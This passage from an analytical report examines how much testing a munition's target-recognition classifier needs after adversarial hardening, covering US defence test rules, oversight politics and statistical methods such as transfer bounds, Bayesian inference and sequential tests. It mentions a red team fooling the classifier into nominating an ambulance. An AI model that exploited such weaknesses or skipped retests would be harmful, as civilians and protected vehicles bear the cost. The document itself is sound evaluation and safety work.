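This exclusion could affect one kind of hardening. A purification filter such as DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which is a form of generative AI. If the developers added such a filter to A, the manual would apply to the classifier, but it would be unclear whether it also applied to the filter. Testers are supposed to evaluate a model together with the components around it, so it would be sensible to test the filter and classifier as one system. The directive has no such exclusion and would cover the whole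 munition.

The gap will probably become more important. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes agreements in May with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on the department's classified networks, and much of what such companies offer is generative AI.

The programme's manager decides what triggers new operational tests after fielding. The manual doesn't list these criteria, but it requires a plan that includes them. A weak plan might include only new sensors and new missions, so B would not trigger a new test. A stronger one would include any change to the weights, thresholds or image processing, and any new enemy technique that had fooled the fielded version. The overall test strategy must also name the measures that testers will need to recheck as the system and the threat change.

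When a programme retrains a model, its test plans must identify the necessary regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find anything the change has broken. The plans must also show how changes in performance relate to prior testing. No other requirement in the manual comes closer to addressing how much evidence A's 3,000 trials provide about B. Elsewhere, the manual tells testers to use all relevant data as fully as possible, from the contractor's own tests to live fire. But it provides no rule for applying A's results to B, and no minimum number of trials for either.

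Testers must instead define for themselves what makes a test adequate. The manual's examples are measures of how varied the test data are and how closely they match the conditions of use. Both are sensible measures, but neither accounts for sample size. A test of fifty representative encounters with protected vehicles could score well on both, yet even with no errors it would leave an upper confidence bound of 5.8%, nearly 60 times the limit in A's claim.

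The manual does name one method that suits B, differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar implementations and treats any inconsistency as a possible fault. Running A and B on the same images is a form of differential testing, although some disagreements will be positive flips rather than faults.

Several other provisions affect which version the testers should examine:

- Test plans must allow for randomness in training, because the same data can produce different models in different runs. If the developers train B again with a new random seed after the test, they have a new version.
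- Evaluations must consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware. A test of B on a workstation isn't enough if the munition will carry a compressed copy.
- The programme must appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data. The agent should also control what the developers learn from each test, since they could otherwise train B on the very images that A got wrong.

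Testers are also expected to support ways of managing the system after fielding, such as returning it to a prior version or a safer mode. For the munition, returning from B to A would restore the version with 3,000 clean trials, but also the weakness that the red team found. It might be better to keep either version and require an operator to approve every nomination until the tests are complete. That only helps if the operator can see the image well enough to recognise an ambulance and the opponent hasn't jammed the data link.

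### The rules applied to version B

The table assumes that A has completed initial operational testing and that the developers changed only the weights.

| Requirement | Does B trigger it? | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: testing after any change | Yes | How much is appropriate, and whether recognising ambulances is a critical safety feature |
| Directive: tailored tests of operating states | Unclear | Whether different behaviour in the same modes makes a revised state |
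| Directive: new senior approval | Only if the munition counts as autonomous and B falls outside A's approval | Whether the algorithms or countermeasures differ substantially |
| Directive: legal review of a modification | Probably | How much evidence about B's errors the lawyers need |
| Manual: regression tests after retraining | Yes | Which earlier tests to repeat, and on how many inputs |
| Manual: operational tests after fielding | Only if the programme's own criteria include such a change | What the criteria should be |
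| Manual: evasion attacks | Yes, if B goes through live-fire testing | The threat model, and how hard the red team should try |

A programme that fielded B without any test would break the directive. It would be much harder to fault a programme that ran B on a stored set of images, saw that the average error rate had barely risen, and considered this an appropriate test, even though the test would miss the extra errors on ambulances.

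The director of operational test and evaluation can demand more. For weapons on the office's oversight list, the director also has to approve any exception to the manual. A cheap munition might not be on that list. The directive's testing rules would still apply to it, but the service buying the munition, which also wants it delivered, would probably decide most of the details.

### Agreeing on the tests before the change

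Britain's rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936. According to The Cove, a professional development site run by the Australian Army, version 1.1 dates from November 2024 and the British standard is "appropriate human oversight". This standard concerns control of the weapon more than evidence about it, but a change of version can affect both. An operator who has supervised A for months will know roughly when it hands over a decision and what kind of mistakes it makes. If hardening lowers the confidence scores and shifts the errors to other vehicles, some of that experience will mislead the operator.

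American medical device regulators have a more definite way to handle retraining. When a manufacturer submits an AI-enabled device to the Food and Drug Administration, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed tests. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

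A weapon programme could adopt a similar plan. Before A's acceptance trials, the developers and testers might agree that the plan would cover adversarial training at limits up to 4/255, with the same architecture, sensor and thresholds. Each new version would have to go through a replay against A, new random trials with protected vehicles, and attacks by a red team that had not helped to train it. A new sensor or a generative filter would fall outside the plan and require the munition to repeat the full acceptance trials. The manual already requires the programme to write down its criteria for testing after fielding, and the plan could naturally be included with them.

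The main advantage of such a plan is that people would decide what "appropriate" and "substantially" mean before they had a result to defend or a delivery date to meet. The main weakness is that an opponent can choose an attack after reading about the weapon or recovering one. Medical device developers can predict many of the changes they will want, such as retraining on data from new hospitals. A weapon programme that meets an unforeseen attack may urgently need a change that the plan doesn't cover. A plan would therefore help most with routine hardening against known kinds of attack.

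### Oversight and pressure for speed in 2026

Applying these rules takes a lot of judgment, so the people who apply them need time and independence. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the proposed budget of the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds. The directive relies on this office to direct tests after a change. If Congress accepted the cut, the office would probably examine fewer changed weapons, or examine them less closely.

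*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that some AI weapons and projects don't closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included target recognition, which is also what the munition's classifier does. This is a reason to doubt that programmes will interpret loose requirements strictly, though it isn't direct evidence that anyone skipped a retest.

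Meanwhile, the department wants to field autonomous weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for a new unmanned weapons command to reach initial capability. The command's mission includes building affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "lagging pace of acquisitions" and says the military has been slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields.

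When the change hardens a model, safety is another reason to move quickly. Until B has been tested, the troops have A, which the red team has already fooled into nominating an ambulance as a target. An opponent who finds the same weakness can exploit it for as long as B is delayed. The directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly, partly so that developers can correct unintended behaviour in time.

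In a letter arguing against haste, Senator Gallego warns that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians, and that a host country might respond by restricting the use of its bases or airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the United States had fielded too quickly. According to DefenseScoop, Gallego also asked whether the group developing these weapons has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

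That warning is a reason both to harden A soon and to test B properly. An untested B might resist the opponent's patterns but attack more ambulances than A even when no opponent interferes. Whether it is riskier to keep using A during the tests or to field B untested depends on how likely the opponent is to find A's weakness before the tests end, and on how many new errors B makes on natural inputs. Nobody can estimate those new errors without running at least some of the tests. The need for speed is therefore a much better argument for faster retests, for example using recorded data and trials prepared in advance, than for skipping them.

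Congress may put parts of the directive into law. Liang describes a draft defence bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that would make the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help evaluators notice when a new version makes a new kind of error. The House version would give the Pentagon more discretion, mostly instructing it to update the directive itself.

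The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to the watchdog group POGO, but an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed. The Senate could still negotiate with the House using the committee's text. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

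If the Senate's language became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the senior review by rewriting the directive. But the directive already contains the standard that Liang quotes from the bill, that weapons be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". That standard does not specify how many of A's trials the munition's testers could count towards B, or how many new ones they should run.

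## Deciding which earlier acceptance results still count

Since the rules don't settle how much of A's acceptance evidence applies to B, testers have to work it out. Some of it is easy to sort. Tests of the airframe, the data link and the abort command still count, provided that B runs on the same processor without slowing anything else down. Results that depend on the classifier's answers are harder. A's 3,000 clean trials gave the programme three different things:

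- **A result.** A's rate of wrong nominations is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This is a statement about A only.
- **A set of recordings.** They show 3,000 random encounters with protected vehicles, and testers may be able to run B on them.
- **A reason for optimism about B**, which started from A's weights.

According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao's *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too harsh because small changes rarely ruin a system. They consider the old evidence still relevant, though less so, but it is hard to say how much less. Retraining a neural network, however, may not be a small change. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial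 Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that performance could change significantly with every update to a fielded model.

### Replaying A's recorded trials through B

The recordings are probably the most useful of the three. If testers run B on all 3,000 encounters and it makes no wrong nominations, B has a clean run of its own, and the usual formula gives it the same bound as A. This works under four conditions:

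- B's developers never saw the recordings.
- The recordings contain raw sensor data, so that B's complete processing chain can run on them.
- The operational profile is the same as when testers drew the encounters.
- B's answers would not have changed what the camera saw next.

The last condition is a problem for a munition that steers itself. Suppose A ignored an ambulance and flew on, but B is less confident and would circle back for another look. The recording has no footage of that second look, so testers can trust a recording only up to the moment when B would have acted differently. If B makes a wrong nomination at that moment, it has failed. Otherwise the encounter is unresolved, and testers need to fly it again or simulate the rest. They shouldn't drop it, since such encounters may well be harder for B.

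A replay can also miss weaknesses that B inherited from A, because A passed every one of these encounters. Suppose A always nominates the ambulance in a rare kind of scene that makes up 0.05% of the profile. The recordings can't include any such scene, or A would have failed its test. If B inherited the weakness, the replay can't reveal it, whereas 3,000 fresh encounters would have a 78% chance of doing so. Fresh encounters would therefore be more informative, though the replay still meets the usual standard, because its 3,000 encounters are a random sample that played no part in B's training.

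All this applies to a single retest. Reusing the recordings for one repaired version after another gradually spoils them.

### Stretching A's result to cover B

Programmes usually have far more unlabelled footage than labelled trials. Testers can use it to measure how often A and B act differently, which limits how much worse B can be. Since two versions that act alike are both right or both wrong, every failure of B is either a failure of A or a disagreement, so

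$$p_B \;\le\; p_A + d$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the failure rates of the two versions and $d$ is their disagreement rate, all measured over the same distribution of situations. This transfer bound requires no labels and no assumptions about how the developers made B.

Adding the disagreement rate to A's bound rarely gives a tight enough limit for B. A's bound is 0.1%, so a disagreement rate of 2% gives a limit of 2.1% for B, 21 times what the claim allows. Most of those disagreements may be harmless, but without labels the testers have to assume that every one is a new failure.

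Suppose hardening changed B much less, and the testers find only 12 disagreements in 30,000 unlabelled inputs. The upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is then 0.065%, and the total is 0.165%. Confidence in the total falls from 95% to 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. To keep 95% overall, the testers would have to calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, which raises the total to 0.193%.

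Even if they found no disagreements, the total would be 0.11%. A's 3,000 trials were only just enough to support a limit of 0.1%, so any uncertainty about B pushes the total over it. If A had completed about 8,500 clean trials, its bound would have been 0.035%, and B could have had those 12 disagreements and stayed within the limit. A programme that expects to harden its model later could therefore save itself trouble by testing the first version more than it needs to.

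Even these figures are too favourable for the munition, because they assume that the 30,000 inputs come from the same distribution as A's trials, which were all encounters with protected vehicles. Unsorted footage would contain every kind of vehicle. If a tenth of the vehicles were protected, all 12 disagreements could be among those roughly 3,000, and the bound on the disagreement rate for protected vehicles would be 0.65%. The testers could sort the footage first, but once they know that a vehicle is protected, they also know that any nomination of it is an error, so they can count B's errors directly without the transfer bound.

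Checking the 12 disagreements by hand is quick and can tighten the bound. The only ones that matter for this claim are those where B nominates a protected vehicle and A does not. If there are none, the upper bound on such cases is 0.01% of all vehicles, or 0.1% of protected ones. Adding A's 0.1% gives 0.2%, which is well below 0.75% but still twice the limit. With some kinds of change, though, B can never nominate a vehicle that A would not, so the added term is zero.

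### What each kind of change preserves

The table applies to the claim about wrong nominations. It assumes that the operational profile has not changed.

| Change to A | Does A's result carry over? | What testers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | No | New random trials, or one replay of the recordings |
| Fine-tuning | Only through the transfer bound | The same, unless A's result had a wide margin |
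| Input purification | No | The same, with the filter and classifier running together |
| Lower nomination threshold | Not automatically | A count of wrong nominations at the new threshold, from A's recorded scores |
| Higher nomination threshold | Yes | A new test of missed targets |
| Detector that can only withhold nominations | Yes | A new test of missed targets, and attacks on the detector |

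Testers have the least basis for relying on earlier results after full retraining, since changing the random seed alone altered many answers in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Fine-tuning usually changes fewer answers, but there is no guarantee about which ones.

Input purification can look safer than it is because it leaves A's weights unchanged. The classifier now receives an altered version of every image, and A's trials provide no evidence about how it handles altered images. If the filter adds random noise, the same image can produce different answers on different runs. Testers should let the filter draw new noise for every trial, as it would in flight, and shouldn't rerun an encounter because of its result.

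If the testers recorded A's scores, they can check a lower threshold without running the classifier again, by counting how many protected vehicles it would have nominated at the new setting. Developers can also use the recordings to choose the threshold. Suppose they set it just above the highest score that A gave to any of the 3,000 protected vehicles. The rate of wrong nominations could then be 0.1% or more only if none of the 3,000 encounters had come from the highest-scoring 0.1% of the profile. The chance of that is just under 5%, so the original bound still holds. This reasoning no longer applies if the developers use the same recordings to adjust anything else.

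### A detector that can only withhold nominations

Some attack detectors leave the classifier unchanged and cancel its nomination when an image looks suspicious. Salako and colleagues explain that, with safety monitors of this type, the new system fails unsafely only in situations where the old system also did, so its failure rate cannot be higher. If A makes fewer than one wrong nomination per thousand encounters, so does A with such a detector, and no new trials are needed to show it. This holds however poor the detector is, even if it cancels nominations at random.

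The details of the design matter a great deal here:

- A's weights, thresholds and image processing have to stay exactly as they were.
- The detector can cancel a nomination but can't choose another vehicle or pass the image to a backup classifier, which could make errors of its own.
- It doesn't slow A down. If the two share a processor and A starts to skip frames, A is no longer doing what the testers saw it do.

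The detector could also change the operational profile. When it cancels the nomination of a real tank, the munition flies on and meets more vehicles, perhaps after dark or closer to a town. The rate of wrong nominations per encounter might rise because these encounters are different. Even if the rate stayed the same, a longer flight would give A more chances to make a mistake.

Commanders could also change the profile by sending the munition to places where they had considered A too easy to fool. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the danger. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new conditions were no more demanding.

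The claim about missed targets has no such protection, so testers have to measure how often the detector withholds correct nominations on natural inputs. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that nobody can estimate how effective a safety monitor is apart from the particular system it guards. Good results for the same detector with another classifier would therefore not be enough to support the claim.

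Separate test teams could easily miss that an opponent might trigger the detector to protect a tank. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a safety board and a security team, each working within its own field, can both find a system acceptable even though a crafted input could make it behave dangerously. The paper proposes writing down each claim about a system together with the evidence for it. For the munition, such a list would immediately show that one claim still holds with the detector in place but another needs retesting.

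### Counting A's record as evidence about B

After most hardening, no claim about A logically carries over to B, but A's good record might still justify some confidence in B. Evaluators can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much. They start with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and update it with the results. Researchers in software reliability have worked on this for decades, because testing alone can never be enough for some systems.

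Littlewood and Strigini made that case in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled writing it in response to requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour. Supporting such a claim at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The munition's claim requires only 3,000 trials, which are expensive but possible, so its evaluators have less need to rely on evidence from A than the makers of an airliner or a self-driving car would.

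Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered a system that fails during its test and is then repaired. Their example was a nuclear reactor's protection software, which had to show a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99% confidence. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, this takes 4,602 trials without a failure. If the software fails on trial 1,000, their calculation requires 5,635 more trials after the repair, because an early failure suggests the software as a whole is less reliable. That is more than the 4,602 a cautious regulator might ask for by treating the repaired software as new. If the failure comes on the last trial, 2,033 more are enough.

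They preferred to state the requirement as a high probability of handling a given number of future demands without failure. Under that rule, a failure always makes the next test longer than the one before.

The model assumes that the repair leaves the true failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright admit that this is not cautious enough, since there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make software. Applied to the munition, the model would count all of A's 3,000 clean trials toward B and require no new ones. The red team's successes wouldn't count against A, because they weren't random trials. The evaluators are trying to find out whether the repair changed the failure rate, and the model would assume that it didn't.

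Bishop and colleagues use past safe operation to decide how quickly to extend the use of a new system. For example, a developer might start with a small fleet of self-driving cars, and each period without an accident would support a somewhat longer or larger deployment. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality, but only 69 million if prior evidence already gives 90% confidence that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers. A munition programme could extend its use of A in a similar way, but if the classifier changed, the earlier record might no longer apply.

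Bishop and colleagues also warn against choosing a prior for mathematical convenience, since it may contain beliefs that nobody can justify. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the evaluator states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports and calculates the worst conclusion compatible with them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the method's use on classifiers as preliminary.

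### What evaluators would have to believe

Littlewood and colleagues carry evidence from an old system, A, to its replacement, B, by adding the belief that B is no worse than A. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that A's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and 90% sure that B's is no higher than A's. There is then at least an 89% chance that both beliefs are correct, in which case B's failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the remaining 11% of cases, B might fail every time, so the worst-case expected failure rate for an untested B is about 11%.

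A few clean trials lower the worst case a lot, because they rule out versions that fail constantly. It falls to 0.5% after 10 trials and 0.104% after 1,000. It can't fall below 0.1%, however many trials B passes, because the evaluator hasn't stated a belief that A is better than that.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about A as the prior for B is too optimistic, even if B is certainly no worse than A. B could still be moderately bad in cases where A would have been terrible. A terrible system would soon fail its trials, but a moderately bad one could easily pass them, so a run without failures is weaker evidence for B's reliability than this prior implies.

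The wording of the belief also matters. An evaluator might think that systems built like B are usually at least as good as systems built like A. That leaves open the possibility that B is inadequate when A happens to be superb. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain how a very long clean record for A could then reduce confidence in B. They avoid this with a stronger belief, that B is no worse than A with probability $\phi$, whatever A's true failure rate is. If A's clean record were unlimited, the confidence that B meets its limit $p$ after $n$ clean trials of its own would be at least

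$$\frac{\phi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\phi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n}+(1-\phi)\,(1-p)^{n}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a stricter goal that the evaluator has some confidence both versions meet. The formula weighs two possibilities, that B meets the stricter goal and that it only just misses its limit. Each clean trial slightly favours the better one. With $p$ = 0.1% and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence in B is as follows:

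| Belief that B is no worse than A ($\phi$) | Clean trials of B needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 2% | 7,592 |

Without any trials of B, the formula reduces to $\phi$, the existing confidence that the change did no harm. Even an unlimited record for A therefore can't raise confidence in an untested B above $\phi$. If $\phi$ is below about 56%, B needs more trials than the 2,995 of an ordinary clean test, although 95% confidence doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two cases.

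A finite test record is worth less than an unlimited one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a self-driving car that had driven through the winter and was about to drive in summer. They were 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios made up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The software was the same in both seasons, and they left changes to the system itself for future work.

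### Why a known loss of accuracy undermines the belief

Salako and colleagues suggest basing $\phi$ on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. That record is fairly good for ordinary bug fixes but very poor for adversarial training. Bunzel matched 184 hardened models with unhardened ones, and only three of the hardened models were more accurate. An evaluator who used that frequency as $\phi$ would set it at about 2%, and the formula would then require more than twice as many trials as testing from scratch.

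That figure is only a rough guide, since overall accuracy isn't the same as the rate of wrong nominations. But in the invented comparison, B nominated five ambulances that A had classified correctly, so it would be unreasonable to believe that B was at least as good as A.

The purpose of the change doesn't establish its effect either. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that developers may change a self-driving car to improve its performance, but that this doesn't imply the car is safer. Likewise, hardening A against attack doesn't imply that A is safer.

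The belief that B is no worse than A might be more plausible with a different hardening method, such as one that raised clean accuracy in a careful comparison with an otherwise identical unhardened model. Even then, the evaluators would need evidence about errors that occur less than once in a thousand encounters. Neither version would be likely to make a wrong nomination in 300 encounters with protected vehicles, so the evaluators would learn almost nothing about which was worse. They would need thousands of encounters to justify a strong belief that B is no worse than A, and they could use that many to test B directly.

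## Sizing the new test on natural inputs

Testers who decide to test B directly can try to show either that it meets the absolute limit of fewer than one wrong nomination per thousand encounters with protected vehicles, or that it is not much worse than A, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Showing non-inferiority often takes fewer trials, and it has a precedent. The National Academies report that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drone video, had no formal performance requirements for its models. Users accepted the models and their updates mainly by agreeing that they worked well enough compared with the existing non-AI systems.

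For the munition, a comparison with A can't replace the absolute test. A's trials showed only that its failure rate is below 0.1%, so if B is at most 0.05 percentage points worse than A, its rate could be as high as 0.15%. To keep B's rate below 0.1%, the margin would have to be zero, and a test of practical size could show that B is no worse than A only if B were actually better.

A comparison is still useful for rejecting a bad version cheaply, before anyone pays for acceptance trials. It can also cover kinds of error for which the programme has set no absolute limit, which for the munition might include missed targets.

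### How many failures to allow

A test with more trials can allow some failures and still support the same limit. Under every plan in the table, a version with a true failure rate of 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last three columns show the chance of passing for versions with lower failure rates.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | True rate 0.01% | True rate 0.03% | True rate 0.05% |
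|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 58% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 71% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 99.9% | 90% | 57% |

The zero-failure test needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good versions. Suppose A's true failure rate was 0.01% and hardening raised it to 0.03% in B. Both rates are well within the limit, but the chance of passing falls from 74% to 41%. B would probably fail, and the programme might abandon a useful defence. Allowing two failures raises B's chance of passing to 71% but more than doubles the number of trials.

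Testers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. *Reliability Test Planning*, older guidance from the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E), sets no default for either and calls for each programme to justify its choice. In one of its examples, a conventional plan with one allowed failure and a 10% consumer's risk requires 7,780 miles of driving, and a good vehicle is rejected 58% of the time. Allowing five failures lowers the producer's risk to 32% but requires 18,550 miles.

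The number of failures a test should allow depends mainly on the ratio between a bad failure rate and a good one. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013) gives a plan that separates a 10% failure rate from a 20% one, with both risks at 10%. The plan needs only 86 trials, but it allows up to 12 failures because the two rates are close. The munition's test needs thousands of trials because its failures are rare.

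Testers have to fix the number of allowed failures before they start. Suppose they plan for none, see one in the first 2,995 trials, and switch to the one-failure plan by adding 1,747 more. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time. If they were also willing to switch to the two-failure plan, it would pass 9.4% of the time, nearly twice the stated risk. They can safely stop early once B has had more failures than the plan allows, because the remaining trials can't change the result.

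### Comparing A and B on the same inputs

The standard way to compare two classifiers on the same inputs is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant inputs, the negative and positive flips. If A and B have the same error rate, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so a large imbalance is evidence that one version is worse.

To show that B is not much worse than A, testers choose a margin $m$ and check that the upper confidence bound on the difference in error rates is below it. If $d$ is the share of discordant inputs and the two versions are in fact equally accurate, the number of shared inputs they need is about

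$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

The value 1.645 gives a 5% chance of accepting a version that is worse by the full margin, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of accepting one that is as good as A. With 2% of inputs discordant and a margin of 0.5 points, $n$ is about 4,950. If the testers instead ran each version on its own random inputs, and both had a 2% error rate, they would need about 9,700 inputs per version, or 19,400 in total. Pairing reduces the number of inputs needed because the same scenes are usually hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

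The estimate of 4,950 inputs is optimistic for a hardened model, since B is probably somewhat worse than A. If B were 0.2 points worse, only 0.3 points of the margin would be left, and the testers would need about 13,700 inputs.

Passing the test might mean little. In the invented comparison of A and B on 20,000 images, B's error rate was 0.2 points higher than A's, with an upper confidence bound of 0.36 points on the difference. B would therefore pass with a 0.5-point margin even though it nominated five ambulances.

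A much narrower margin, applied only to protected vehicles, would make the new test require more encounters than the zero-failure test. With a margin of 0.05 points and 0.04% of encounters discordant, the formula gives about 9,900 encounters, more than three times as many. The formula also becomes unreliable, because the testers would expect only about four flips.

### Labelling only the disagreements

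Of the 4,950 inputs, people need to label only those on which the two versions disagree. These would be about 100 flips, plus any images that both versions got wrong in different ways.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this idea into a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. A standard formula requires about 46,000 labels to measure one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. If the old and new models differ on no more than 10% of inputs, their method can measure the change in accuracy with the same precision and reliability using about 22,000 inputs, of which people label only 2,188. The method assumes that unlabelled inputs are cheap to collect and that their distribution doesn't change.

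A more recent method also lets testers stop as soon as the result is clear. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tested it on 785 pairs of old and new models, usually with a tolerance of one point. Many harmless updates changed so few answers that the disagreement rate alone cleared them, as with the transfer bound, and people labelled nothing. Harmless updates that changed more than 1% of answers needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every sampled input.

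The harmless updates were mostly routine retraining and compression, which typically changed fewer than 0.1% of answers. None was adversarial hardening, which would probably change many more answers and so require more labels.

Both methods measure the difference between B and A, not B's own failure rate. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, tried to estimate the new model's rate as well by adjusting the old model's known rate for the cases where the two models disagreed. They tested an updated heart-rhythm classifier on 4,302 recordings and labelled only the 307 disagreements. From these they estimated that the new model correctly cleared 87.5% of false alarms. On a second, fully labelled set of recordings, it cleared 88.9%.

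That suits a medical screening tool well, but the method requires assumed values for the old model's rate and the share of true cases. In the second set, the old model cleared 81.4% of false alarms, nearly nine points more than the assumed 72.7%. An error of even a tenth of a point in A's assumed rate would make the method useless for the munition's claim.

These methods also reduce the number of images that need labels, but not the number of flights needed to collect them. At five seconds per label, the speed Renggli and colleagues assume, one person could label 2,188 images in about three hours. Flying a munition past an ambulance costs far more than labelling the resulting image. Labelling only the disagreements is therefore most useful for searching large amounts of existing footage.

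### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

Sequential tests, which let testers stop at any point, can save trials as well as labels. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a type called testing by betting. A version for the munition's limit could work like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each encounter without a wrong nomination, multiply the score by 0.9999/0.999, which raises it by about 0.09%.
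3. After each wrong nomination, divide the score by 10.
4. Accept B if the score ever reaches 20.

If B's true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1, which equals 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If the rate is higher, the average multiplier is below 1. In both cases, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to at most one in twenty, however often the testers check it.

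B would pass after 3,327 trials without a wrong nomination, about 11% more than the fixed test requires. Each wrong nomination would add about 2,560 trials, but the testers wouldn't have to decide in advance how many wrong nominations to allow. On average, a version with a true rate of 0.01% would pass after about 4,500 trials, and one with a rate of 0.03% after about 14,300.

Such a long test could be a problem for a programme that has to book range time. The international standard *Reliability testing* includes sequential plans with a low maximum number of trials. With one of these plans, a programme could stop early when B is clearly good or clearly bad, without risking a very long test.

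### Concentrating trials where flips cluster

If A and B differ mostly in certain conditions, testers can draw more inputs from those conditions and adjust the weights afterwards, which is a form of importance sampling. Suppose 10% of the footage shows fog, and 11% of foggy images and 1% of the others flip, which makes 2% overall. If the testers drew 27% of their sample from fog and gave each foggy image correspondingly less weight, they would need about 3,750 images instead of 4,950.

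That saves about a quarter of the sample in a comparison, but it can make a zero-failure test worse. Suppose the testers run 1,500 encounters in fog and 1,500 in clear weather, with no failures. Clear weather makes up 90% of the profile but received half the trials. All of B's remaining failures could occur in clear weather, so the upper bound for the whole profile is 0.18% instead of 0.1%. The testers should add extra fog trials to a full random sample rather than replace part of it.

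Extra trials in fog are worth adding because a random sample of 3,000 encounters would include only about 300 in fog. Even with no errors in those 300, the upper bound on the error rate in fog would be about 1%. If commanders expect to use the munition mainly in fog, they need a separate claim about its performance there, supported by its own trials.

Testers can also use another AI model to predict which labels will be informative, but this can increase the number of labels they need if they almost never check its confident predictions. If they label a certain kind of image only one time in a hundred, each labelled image stands for 100, and one unexpected label could outweigh all the other evidence. A sequential test has to allow for that possibility even if it never happens, so evidence builds up slowly. Zhou and colleagues found that a common sampling rule needed more labels as the predicting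 model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. They solve this by setting a minimum chance of labelling each input, in proportion to how over-optimistic the prediction could be.

### Recordings, simulation and a small live sample

The largest savings come from replacing live flights with recordings or simulation. In its manual on test strategies, DoD (2024) requires programmes to assess how much independent testing they need and how much earlier data they can use. Relevant factors include how closely the test environment reflects operations and how serious a failure would be, and both are reasons for caution with the munition.

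Simulation is most useful for situations that are rare or dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense requires testers to validate simulations before relying on them and to identify which test data are real and which are synthetic. Testers shouldn't simply count clean simulated encounters as live ones. DOT&E warns against pooling data from different test events to calculate average reliability, and recommends statistical methods that account for the conditions of each event.

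Those methods can save a lot of testing. In DOT&E's driving example, a Bayesian plan that used earlier information and allowed one failure required 2,940 miles instead of 7,780, with a producer's risk of 5%. The saving depends on the earlier information being relevant, which is less certain after a model has been hardened.

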